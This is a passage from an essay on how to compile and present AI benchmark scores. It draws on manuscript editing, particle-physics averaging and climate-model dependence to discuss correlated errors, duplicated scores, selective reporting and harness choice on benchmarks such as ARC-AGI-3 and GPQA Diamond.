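The second score raises the effective number of independent scores from 1 to 1.11, and the next three together add only 0.08. No matter how many such scores were added, the effective number would not exceed 1.25. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that a set of dependent information sources in general is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

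The correlation of 0.8 is invented, but researchers have measured a substantial correlation between the errors of AI models that act as graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 people as the right answer for each pair. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of graders was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more graders with the same average correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6.

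All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of all pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed, and the models may share a defensible reading that most people rejected. But the effective number also stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on three other tasks, including one where the graders chose the better of two answers. If several testers use AI graders from different companies, a compiler should not assume that the graders' errors are independent.

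### Biases and copies

A bias that every source shares never averages out. If each tester's score is b points too high, the mean of n scores is

S + b + (the average of the testers' separate misses)

and more scores shrink only the last term. Suppose a popular grading model gives a talkative AI model 3 points too many, and each tester also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. One score then has a typical miss of about 3.4 points. The mean of 100 scores still has a typical miss of 3.0 points, although its apparent standard error has fallen from 1.5 to 0.15. The extra scores have mostly made readers more confident in a wrong number. The same would happen if every tester published only the best of several runs.

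Copies are an extreme case of overlap. In the last section's example, four sources reported 82% from one test run and a fifth reported 78% from another. The mean of the five scores is 81.2%, but it counts the first run four times. Counting each run once gives a mean of 80%.

The formula also works here if ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. Six of the ten pairs are copies with a correlation of 1, and the other four have a correlation of 0 if the two runs are independent. The average is 0.6, which gives an effective number of about 1.5. This is below two because the plain mean gives one run four times the weight of the other. Deleting the three duplicates before averaging raises the effective number to two. Tracing scores can therefore improve the average as well as show how uncertain it is.

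### Why the list alone cannot give the correlation

The spread of scores in one entry depends on σ²(1 − ρ), so many combinations of σ and ρ produce the same spread. All the rows below fit five scores with a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

| Correlation ρ | Typical miss of one score, σ | Effective number | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
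| 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 4.0 | 1.04 | 3.9 |

No statistical test on the five numbers can show which of these rows is right, because a shared error leaves the differences between scores unchanged. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* found that a combined result is quite sensitive to how dependent its sources are, so the choice of row matters a great deal.

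Kohli could measure the correlation because each sentence pair had a right answer that didn't come from the models. A compiler of benchmark scores has no such reference for S, the model's average score over many faultless runs. Question-by-question records do not fully solve this problem, because two runs of one model share many wrong answers even when the testers' errors are unrelated.

A compiler could estimate the correlation between two testers' errors by rerunning many models under a carefully checked setup and using those results as the reference. The errors would be correlated if both testers scored the same models too high and the same models too low. This takes many entries and a lot of computing, and the reference runs must not share the testers' faults.

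Without such a study, the compiler can still give bounds for the effective number of scores and the standard error of their mean. As long as the errors are not negatively correlated, the effective number is between 1 and n, and the standard error is between σ/√n and σ. For five scores with a σ of 2 points, the standard error is between 0.9 and 2.0 points. If the compiler can show that two of the five have unrelated errors, averaging those two alone gives a standard error of 1.4 points, regardless of where the other three came from.

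These bounds depend on a value for σ from outside the list. Reruns with the same harness vary only by luck, so their spread understates σ. The bounds also exclude any bias that σ does not cover. It would therefore be more honest to print "five scores, two known to come from separate runs" than an effective number of 1.2, which would lead readers to think the compiler knows ρ.

The system Reuel and colleagues describe in Evaluation Cards flags a result as "multi-party" when more than one party has reported it, but does not yet check whether they ran separate tests. It also labels each party based on the tester's relationship to the developer given in the record. A leaderboard that republishes a developer's score could therefore look like a second source.

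### How particle physicists combine conflicting measurements

Particle physics has something close to a critical apparatus for numbers in the *Review of Particle Physics*. The Particle Data Group (PDG), an international team of physicists, compiles it from measurements of particles' masses, lifetimes and other properties. The 2024 edition added 2,717 measurements to the 46,838 in earlier editions. The current edition adds another 3,200 from 903 papers, according to PDG's *Highlights of the 2026 Edition of the Review of Particle Physics* (2026).

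Each entry starts with the adopted value and then lists the measurements it is based on. In a sample PDG entry for a property of the neutral pion, the first line is "3.32 ± 0.29 OUR AVERAGE". One of the measurements below it is 3.0 ± 1.0, listed with the number of recorded events, the label ADLARSON 17A, a code for the technique and the reaction observed. The label works like a siglum, identifying a paper by an author's name and the year. A footnote names the facility in Mainz that produced the data.

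PDG also prints relevant measurements that it leaves out of the average, in a separate group and often with a comment. It may leave one out, for example, because it has no error estimate, rests on a questionable assumption, has been replaced by a later result, or clearly conflicts with more reliable data. It also leaves out a measurement that "is not independent of other results". A compiler of AI scores should treat a known copy the same way, so that readers can see the number but it does not count twice.

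For the rest, PDG calculates a weighted mean. A measurement xᵢ with a stated error δᵢ gets the weight wᵢ = 1/δᵢ², so one with half the error counts four times as much. The error of the mean is 1/√(Σwᵢ). PDG then checks whether the N measurements disagree more than their stated errors predict:

χ² = Σ wᵢ(x̄ − xᵢ)²

where x̄ is the weighted mean. If the stated errors are right and independent, χ² should be about N − 1. When χ²/(N − 1) is 1 or less and there are no known problems, PDG accepts the result. When it is somewhat above 1, PDG keeps the mean but multiplies its error by a scale factor:

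S = √(χ² / (N − 1))

The PDG reasons that at least one experiment has probably underestimated its error. Because nobody knows which, the PDG enlarges all the errors by the same factor, S (unrelated to the S that stands for a model's true score). If χ²/(N − 1) is very large, it may print no average.

For example, an older entry for the mass of the neutral kaon averages four measurements. With each experiment's separate error estimates combined, they are 497.583 ± 0.021, 497.625 ± 0.031, 497.661 ± 0.033 and 497.742 ± 0.085 MeV. Their weighted mean is 497.614, with an error of 0.015. But χ² is about 6.7 instead of the expected 3, so S is 1.5 and the printed error is 0.022. Further down, the entry also lists a 1967 measurement of 497.44 ± 0.50 among the data not used in the average.

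This method protects readers when measurements disagree, but not when they agree because of a shared error. In the invented list of five scores, χ²/(N − 1) is only 0.2, so the scale factor would not apply. If the compiler wrongly treated the scores as independent, the printed error would be 0.9 points instead of 1.8.

Counting copies as separate runs makes the method less reliable. If the two runs that gave 82% and 78% each have an error of 1.5 points, the typical variation between runs on SWE-bench Verified, PDG's formula gives 80 ± 2.0. If the compiler mistakes the four copies of 82% for separate runs, the formula gives 81.2 ± 0.8. The copies pull the mean towards 82% and shrink the error, which hides most of the disagreement between the two runs.

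When experiments are known to share an error, PDG averages the measurements using only their individual errors and adds the shared error afterwards. In the invented example, the individual errors are 0.9 points each, and averaging reduces them to 0.4. Averaging doesn't reduce the shared error, which is 2 × √0.8, or about 1.8 points. The combined error is √(0.4² + 1.8²), which is still about 1.8. This procedure avoids the false precision, but it requires knowing the size of the shared error.

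Experimental physicists often publish estimates of their errors, but testers of AI models usually do not. The record format that Batzner and colleagues designed for Every Eval Ever has fields for standard errors and confidence intervals, but contributors can fill them only if the source reported those figures. Under the rules of the Particle Data Group (PDG), a score without an error estimate could appear in the list but not in the average. PDG also excludes nearly all preprints and conference reports, which would remove much of the evidence about AI models.

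More basically, the neutral kaon has one mass, while a model can have a different correct score for each setup. Applying the scale factor mechanically to LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores of 0.637 and 0.488 would give about 0.56 ± 0.07. No test produced a score of 0.56, and the wide error would make a known difference between two harnesses look like uncertainty. PDG would probably refuse to average scores so far apart.

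PDG notes that the random errors in its data are often at least as large as the systematic ones. For AI agents, the systematic errors are often larger. Changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro by 9.5 points, far more than the usual variation between runs. PDG mentions one exception in its own field, where physicists apply different techniques to the same data and get different results. In those cases, it often prints a range instead of an average. A range would suit scores from different harnesses better than the scale factor, as long as the list also names the harness behind each end.

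PDG's advice on choosing data carries over best to benchmark scores. PDG cites an analysis by the physicist B. N. Taylor, who compared several ways of averaging inconsistent measurements and concluded that the choice of formula matters less than the choice of which data to include. Sometimes the outlier is wrong, but it is not rare for most of the measurements to be wrong instead, and no simple formula handles both cases well. Because PDG lists the measurements, readers who disagree with its choice of data can calculate a different average.

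### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists often have sources that agree, unlike those for the kaon, and need to know how much weight to give that agreement. The third Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP3) compared simulations from about two dozen climate models, run by research centres around the world. Many studies averaged the results as if each model were a separate source, but the centres had shared methods and results for years. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009) argued that the differences among the models therefore most likely understated the real uncertainty.

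Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated how many independent models the 24 amounted to. They mapped each model's errors by comparing its simulation of the late twentieth century with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall, wind and air temperature. They then measured how similar the maps were.

The models' error maps were similar. For rainfall from December to February, the correlation between a single model's errors and the average error of all the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.81. Pennell and Reichler removed the pattern the maps shared and still found only about 7.5 to 9 effective models, depending on the method. With the pattern left in, one method gave three or four.

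For benchmark scores, the lower figure is the better comparison, because an error common to all testers is the one that a list hides best. The numbers are not directly comparable with those from the formula above, though. The method that gave three or four uses the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations:

effective number = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

For five sources with equal correlations of 0.8, this gives 1.4 instead of 1.2, so anyone who reports an effective number should say which formula they used.

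Some of the similarity came from shared code. Nine pairs of models still had significantly correlated errors after Pennell and Reichler removed the common pattern, and each pair came from the same centre or shared parts of its code. But dropping one model from each of six pairs raised the effective number of models by less than 10%, because most of the dependence was spread across all the models. Similarly, a compiler who deletes every copied benchmark score may find that the errors in the remaining scores are still related.

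Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, used publications and online documentation to trace the code ancestry of 167 models. They warn that a centre can copy an existing model's code and develop it under a new name, so users may assume that the two are unrelated. Testers can also develop a copied benchmark harness under a new name, which may mislead readers in the same way.

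Kuma and colleagues also explain why a model's output is a poor guide to its ancestry. Two climate models may give similar results because they share code or because both represent the climate well. In an earlier experiment they describe, researchers built a set of water-flow models with known code relationships but could not recover the full family tree from the models' output.

Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024) summarises the published version of the study, which sorted the models into 14 families. The three largest made up about 70% of the models in CMIP6, the sixth round of the project, compared with 52% in the fifth. Kuma and colleagues tried weighting the models so that a model's descendants share its weight. If model A has descendants B and C, and C has descendants D and E, then D and E each get less weight than B. This lowered the average climate sensitivity, a measure of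 how much the models warm when carbon dioxide doubles, by about 0.25°C in CMIP6 but made almost no difference in the fifth round.

Climate models with shared ancestry did not always agree. The six CMIP6 models in the Hadley Centre's family had very similar climate feedbacks, but models within the two largest families, with 17 and 14 members, varied widely in climate sensitivity because their developers had adjusted the shared parts differently. A family tree therefore shows which sources might have the same errors, but not how strongly those errors correlate. Similarly, knowing that two testers both use EleutherAI's harness, with different prompts and providers, does not establish how strongly their errors correlate.

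Weighting by ancestry also has risks. Giving each harness equal weight would stop a popular one from dominating the average, but a buggy harness with one user would then count as much as a sound one with ten. Kuma and colleagues note a similar problem in climate research, where weighting for diversity can give outliers too much influence.

Even climate scientists have not settled what independence means. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2018) reviewed the methods in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* and found no generally accepted way to decide whether models are independent. They point out that good models should agree wherever the evidence is strong, because they all represent the same climate. Two models with similar output may also have different errors, if their results lie on opposite sides of the observations.

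That argument depends on having observations to check against, as climate scientists do when they compare a simulated twentieth century with the real one. A benchmark score has no measured true value outside the tests themselves, and correct scores from different setups do not have to converge.

AI testers have some advantages over climate modelers. They can often rerun a test within hours or days, whereas nobody can yet observe the climate of 2100. Many also use public harnesses and could name the exact version, while the code of most climate models is not public.

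### What an untraced score can still show

An untraced score that matches the others adds almost nothing, because a copy would match too. A score that differs widely from them is more useful. Suppose an entry lists 81%, 82% and 82% for a model on SWE-bench Verified, and a website of unknown reliability gives 70%. The 70% cannot be a faithful copy of the other scores. Chance is also very unlikely to explain it, since single runs with the same setup seldom differ by more than about four points.

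If one source's 70% comes from a genuine run of the same model, then some difference in setup changes the result, perhaps another scaffold, a tighter time limit or a faulty provider. One such run refutes the claim that the model scores about 82% however people test it, even if a hundred other sources report 82%. But it does not show which part of the setup made the difference, how common that setup is, or which score a reader should prefer.

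The number could also be a typo, made up, or a score for an older version of the model. A compiler can check by rerunning the benchmark with a few common scaffolds and resource limits. If one of these runs gives about 70%, the entry gains a score with a known setup, and the compiler no longer needs the website's number as evidence.

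## Choosing the score to print first and explaining the choice

After a compiler has traced the scores in an entry and set aside the copies, several scores may remain. The compiler has to print one of them first, and many readers will read only that one. Editors of old texts have rules for this choice, and some of these rules work better than others for benchmark scores.

### How editors choose between readings

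The simplest rule is to find the most reliable manuscript and print its wording wherever it makes sense. The French medievalist Joseph Bédier defended a version of this rule in 1928, preferring to print one good manuscript and correct only its obvious mistakes. He had noticed that nearly all the family trees other editors drew for manuscripts had exactly two main branches. When two branches disagree, neither has a majority, so the editor is free to choose.

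A compiler can always print the score from one trusted tester. This is quick, and it stops the compiler from favouring a particular model. But a trusted tester can still get some scores wrong, as HELM did when it gave Pythia-6.9B a zero because of a line break.

Another rule is to follow the majority of independent manuscript families. In one passage of Vegetius that Damon quotes, two of the three families have *perscribam* ("I shall write out") and the third has *describam* ("I shall describe"), so the editor prints *perscribam*.

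Comparing scores with the majority helps to identify errors. If three testers run the same setup separately and get 81%, 82% and 70%, the third result is probably wrong. But if two testers use one scaffold and a third uses another, the majority shows only which scaffold is more popular, not which setup to choose.

When there are only two manuscript branches, an editor can ask which reading is more likely to have given rise to the other. In the preface to Columella's book on farming, a passage about acquiring wealth honourably continues with *relinquendique* ("and of leaving it") in one branch and *retinendique* ("and of keeping it") in the other. Both make sense. But leaving wealth implies someone to leave it to, and the sentence names nobody, so a scribe is more likely to have simplified "leaving" to "keeping" than to have made the opposite change. The editor therefore prints *relinquendique*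 and gives no explanation, because trained readers know the principle.

The same reasoning applies to a faulty score. If Pythia's true score was low but above zero, software that stopped at the first line break would turn it into zero. No similar fault would turn a true zero into a set of real answers, some of them correct. The score above zero explains the zero, so it should come first.

Sometimes every source inherits the same mistake. In Apuleius' *Metamorphoses*, the manuscript from which the others descend has *proprio*, a misspelling of *proripio*. Two later scribes corrected it, and the editor prints their correction. The equivalent in a benchmark is a faulty task or answer key, which someone has to repair in the benchmark itself.

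### Twelve runs and six possible numbers

Editors use all these rules to find a wording that somebody once wrote. When two scores are both correct, the publisher needs a different kind of rule, such as printing the result from a standard setup, the average, the range or the highest result.

The choice can greatly change the printed number. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. With the standard harness, models from all companies play through one bare-bones interface, and each model chooses what to write down for later moves. The provider adapter uses OpenAI's own features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between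 moves and summarise long histories.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score for each harness at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A publisher could get any of the following from these twelve runs.

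| Rule | Printed result |
|---|---|
| Standard harness, maximum effort | 62.7% |
| Provider adapter, maximum effort | 98.6% |
| Mean of all runs | 71.5% |
| Median of all runs | 79.7% |
| Range | 17.5% to 99.9% |
| Highest | 99.9% |

The mean and the median are the worst choices here. No run came within eight points of the mean or within 16 points of the median, and both would have been different if ARC Prize had tested more effort levels with one harness than with the other.

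The range is accurate but too wide to be very useful. It is more informative to give a separate range for each harness, 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. These ranges show that reasoning effort matters a great deal with the standard harness and very little with the adapter.

### The case for one number from one fixed setup

Most people look up a score to compare models, and a single fixed setup has a statistical advantage for that purpose. Errors that testers share make a list of scores less informative, as the last section explained, but errors that two models share help a comparison between them because they cancel out. If one tester's harness lowers every model's score by three points, the gap between any two models stays the same.

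Suppose each score has a typical error of σ, and the errors in the two models' scores have a correlation of r. The typical error of the gap between them is then

σ × √(2 × (1 − r))

If σ is 2 points, the gap between two models' scores has a typical error of 2.8 points when the scores come from unrelated testers. If one tester measured both models and the errors in the two scores have a correlation r of 0.8, the typical error falls to 1.3 points. A table with one column of scores from a single careful tester can therefore rank models better than a longer list of scores from many testers.

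Fixing serious faults in a benchmark can also leave the ranking almost unchanged. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Some instructions were too specific, some grading programs checked too little, and some tasks broke when outside software changed. The repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points, but their order barely changed (Spearman correlation 0.958, where 1 means an identical order).

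Spearman's formula shows how small the change was. If D is the number of places an agent moved and n is the number of agents, then

correlation = 1 − 6 × ΣD² / (n × (n² − 1))

A rank correlation of 0.958 across 19 agents means the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved by one or two places. A reader who only wanted to know which agents were strongest could have used the faulty version without much harm, but comparing one agent's old score with another's new score could have misled them by as much as 12 points.

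This argument has limits. In the same study, switching the OpenAI model from the Codex scaffold to Terminus 2 lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. More time per task closed the gap, so the time limit caused the drop. Repairing the tasks left the order almost intact because it affected most agents in a similar way. But a change of scaffold or time limit may help some models much more than others, and then the errors no longer cancel. The MMLU scores changed order in this way when the harness changed.

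The other argument for publishing one number is that different sources' scores often agree, so listing them all would waste space. Epoch AI compared scores on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question science test, for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error of Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
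| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. The developers' scores look broadly honest here, but with a standard error of 2.6 points, the test could detect only exaggerations of more than five points.

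Much of that standard error probably doesn't belong in this comparison. If a model scores 85% on 198 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is about √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or 2.5 points. But the developer and Epoch AI used the same questions, so this error should mostly cancel when their scores are compared.

Also, six of the seven developers that published a score reported a higher one than Epoch AI found, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. The eighth, Mistral, had not published a score for its model, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. If each published score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch AI's, at least six of seven would be higher about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence of a small upward bias, which could come from better prompts or from picking the best of a few runs.

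Some gaps are larger. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and averaged 55%, give or take three points. It attributed the gap to different settings but could not identify them, because testers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

### When the seller chooses the score

A developer can publish an inflated score without inventing anything. It only has to run the test several times and report the best result.

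Suppose the model's true average is S and single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of σ, following the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Let Φ(z) be the chance that one run scores below S + zσ. The chance that all k runs score below that level is Φ(z) multiplied by itself k times, or Φ(z)ᵏ. Turning this into an average gives

expected best score = S + σ × ∫ z × k × φ(z) × Φ(z)ᵏ⁻¹ dz

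where φ is the density of the normal distribution. For five runs the integral is about 1.16. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the typical figure for SWE-bench Verified, the expected gain is

1.5 × 1.16 ≈ 1.7 points

The gain is about 0.8 points with two runs and 2.3 with ten. Developers often advertise leads this small. If two models are equally good, and one developer publishes the best of five runs while the other publishes its only run, the first will have the higher score five times out of six, because all six runs are equally likely to be the highest.

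A developer that has done five runs could instead publish their mean, which would have no upward bias and a typical error of only 0.7 points. Anthropic, for example, averaged its SWE-bench Verified score over five runs for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 for Opus 4.6. Publishing the best run is also fairly harmless if the developer says how many runs it did, since readers can then subtract the expected gain.

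*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) described undisclosed selection of results on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. A few companies had privately tested many versions of their models and could choose which results to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Singh, Nan and colleagues argued from simulations that such selection raises ratings. They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, and the copies received different ratings.

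LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, denied treating any developer unfairly. It also objected that the simulation attributed real differences in quality to luck. A company that tests several versions and releases the one people like best may have released a better model.

Both sides have a point, and extending the formula shows how much of the winner's lead is luck. If τ is the standard deviation of the versions' true quality, the winner's score is expected to exceed the average version's by c × √(σ² + τ²), where c is again 1.16 for five versions. Luck accounts for σ² / (σ² + τ²) of that lead, or all of it if the versions are identical, and the rest is real. If σ is 1.5 points and τ is 3, the winner is expected to score 3.9 points above the average version, of which 3.1 are real improvement and 0.8 are luck.

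A fresh test of the winning version removes the part of its score that came from luck. But the version tested has to be the one the public gets. Critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Choosing between setups can raise a score much more than choosing between runs. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in its opening summary without naming the harness there. That score, the highest of ARC Prize's twelve results, came from the "high" effort level. Maximum effort scored 98.6%, the figure The Next Web found in the draft OpenAI had sent to journalists in advance.

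The difference between 98.6% and 99.9% hardly matters, but many news reports, including The Next Web's, compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%, still an enormous improvement. ARC Prize had published both of Astra's scores on launch day, so nobody had concealed the lower one. The news reports had repeated the number in the announcement.

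*Fortune* compared archived copies of the announcement and found that OpenAI had also changed five scores after publishing it. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. A score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, and Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told *Fortune* that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. Chen suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. A critical apparatus would do this by keeping the old score and adding the reason for replacing it.

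### Who could act as editor

The person who chooses the adopted score needs to understand the harnesses, see the run details and have nothing to gain from the result. A developer usually meets the first two conditions but not the third. The maintainers of Every Eval Ever decline to choose between valid runs, so the most plausible candidates are benchmark owners and independent testers.

ARC Prize comes fairly close. It publishes its testing policy, its code and, for ARC-AGI-3, replays of each game. Staff and board members with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about its models. Three academics review the policy but don't check individual results. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies but discloses them, and its policy bars donors from editing or delaying results.

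ARC Prize's methods also have weaknesses. It publishes a single run for each setup, so its scores partly reflect luck. Its policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but the twelve GPT-6 Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each. Either the published rule is out of date or the cap doesn't apply to those totals. ARC Prize should explain which, as an editor should explain any departure from a stated rule.

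Even a benchmark owner with no stake in any model may want the benchmark to look difficult and important, and that could affect which setup the owner chooses as standard.

Epoch AI has no model to sell. Philanthropic grants and donations pay for most of its benchmarking, although some projects are commissioned. It covers many benchmarks. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, publishes its settings and lets readers inspect most of the answers. For tests it doesn't run itself, it takes scores from official leaderboards or the original publications and names the source.

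Even a score from consistent testing needs explanation. Epoch AI gives Yi-34B-Chat 15% on GPQA Diamond, although guessing among four options would score about 25%. The model often failed to write its answer in the required form, and the grader gave those answers no points. The score is correct under Epoch AI's rules, but without the explanation a reader would take it as a measure of only the model's scientific knowledge.

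The benchmark's owner is probably best placed to define the standard setup, and an independent tester is probably best placed to choose among the scores that different organisations report. A developer should be able to submit a rival score and argue for it, as a scholar can propose a correction to an editor.

### An entry for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and ARC Prize again used both harnesses for testing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the provider adapter. ARC Prize's summary table, *Results*, has one ARC-AGI-3 column with one score per model or model family. It lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6, so the column mixes scores from the two harnesses.

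A full apparatus entry could look like this.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | How well does GPT-6.2 Astra play ARC-AGI-3 with the same interface as other companies' models? |
| Adopted score | 70.3% |
| Source of the adopted score | ARC Prize's run with the standard harness, as Faisal reports it |
| Other score | 100% |
| Source of the other score | ARC Prize's run with the provider adapter, from ARC Prize's summary table and Faisal |
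| Difference in setup | The adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. With the standard harness, the model has only the notes it chooses to keep. |
| Reason for the choice | The question is about comparing companies, and the adapter differs from one company to another. |
| Case for the other score | The adapter is closer to how OpenAI's own products run the model. |
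| Independence | One organisation ran both tests. News reports that repeat the scores add no evidence. |
| Doubt | ARC Prize's policy is to publish a single run. Neither source gives the reasoning effort. |

An expert could shorten all this to "70.3] *standard*; 100 *adapter*", with a key to explain the labels.

Either number alone would mislead readers. If they saw only 100%, they would think that OpenAI's model ranks first or ties for first on this benchmark. Seeing only 70.3%, they would think that the games are still hard for the model, although it gets a perfect score when it can remember its own reasoning. The comparison with other models also depends on the harness.

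| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard scores come from Faisal. In November, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave 79% as Fable 5.2's standard score. An entry for that model should list both standard scores, but Fable 5.2 beats Astra on either one. ARC Prize's table gives the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 without details, but it is presumably an adapter score, because the model scored much lower with the standard harness.

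OpenAI would probably object to the choice of 70.3%. It made the argument in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When the engineers kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

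This resembles the reasoning behind *relinquendique*. The engineers started from a puzzlingly low score and found that a loss of memory helped to explain it, just as a scribe's simplification explains *retinendique*. They also argued that their settings match how people use the model in ChatGPT and Codex. If so, the standard harness tests the model in a setup that few customers use.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores avoid company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But a common interface can suit some models better than others. If one company trains its model to rely on retained reasoning and another does not, removing that reasoning from both hurts the first model more.

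The 70.3% should nevertheless come first in a table that compares companies. The adapter scores are so close to the maximum that they hardly separate the models, and each company designs the features its adapter uses. For someone deciding whether to build a product on OpenAI's API, the 100% is the better guide and should come first. The two entries would list the same scores and sources under different questions.

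### Marking doubt

Editors can also show doubt about a reading without writing *suspectum*. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, one editor prints *capiat* but lists *faciat*, from one or more thirteenth-century manuscripts, with the comment *fort. recte*, "perhaps rightly". In Apuleius, the description of a ragged robber includes the puzzling word *reluctabant*. The editor keeps it, but the note lists three scholars who explain it in different ways and a fourth who proposed two replacements. As Damon points out, such a list gives readers plenty of reason to distrust the word, even though the editor accepts none of the alternatives.

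For Claude 3.5 Sonnet's entry on GPQA Diamond, a compiler could print Epoch AI's 55%, because it comes from 16 runs with published settings, and list Anthropic's 65% with the note "perhaps rightly", because it may be correct for settings that nobody has identified. That note would be more accurate than calling the 65% an error, and more useful than leaving a blank.

Explanatory notes take time to read, so some editions use grades. The United Bible Societies' *Greek New Testament*, an edition for translators, grades each reading it discusses from A to D. In the fourth edition (1993), A means the text is certain, B that it is almost certain, C that the committee had difficulty deciding, and D that it had great difficulty deciding.

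Kent D. Clarke criticised these grades in *Textual Optimism* (1997). Fewer than a tenth of the graded passages had an A in the third edition, but more than a third had one in the fourth, and almost none had a D. Both editions print the same Greek wording, and Clarke argued that no new evidence justified the greater confidence. Some of the increase may have come from changes the committee made, since it replaced many of the passages it discussed and reworded the definitions of the letters. A reader who compares the two editions can't easily tell how much of the change reflects better evidence.

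Grades for benchmark scores could drift in the same way, especially if developers put pressure on whoever awards them. Tying each letter to facts anyone can check would make drift harder. An A could require two separately run tests with the same documented setup and results within the expected variation. A single documented run could get a B, a score with missing settings a C, and a score of unknown origin a D. A grade could then rise only if someone ran another test or published the missing details.

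Such a grade would describe how well the evidence supports a score for its own setup, not whether that setup was the right one to print first. If ARC Prize published the missing details and a second organisation confirmed the 70.3%, the score would deserve an A, but OpenAI's objection to the standard harness would be as strong as before. The compiler should therefore state any doubt about the choice of setup separately from the grade.

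Some editors leave the choice open. The *Editio Critica Maior*, a very detailed edition of the Greek New Testament, splits its main line of text in two where the editors could not decide between readings, and prints both. The smaller Nestle-Aland edition has to print one continuous text, so it prints one reading at those places and marks them with a diamond in the apparatus.

A table can print both results side by side, but a ranking has to sort the models by one of them. A mark like the diamond could go beside each model whose position would change under the other setup. If the three models above were ranked by their standard scores, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would need the mark, but Gemini 4 Argon would not.

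## How readers use one number and several

Notes and warning marks help only readers who look at and understand them. Classicists disagree about how many readers of critical editions do either, and whether the rest should have to.

### A quarrel over who reads the notes

The classicist Tom Keeline argued in *The apparatus criticus in the digital age* (2017) that the printed apparatus is "almost unusable even for the most advanced readership". Its notes are in Latin and full of symbols, and nothing in the main text shows which lines have notes. The editor's chosen wording is the most prominent on the page, so readers trust it even where the editor barely preferred it to the alternatives.

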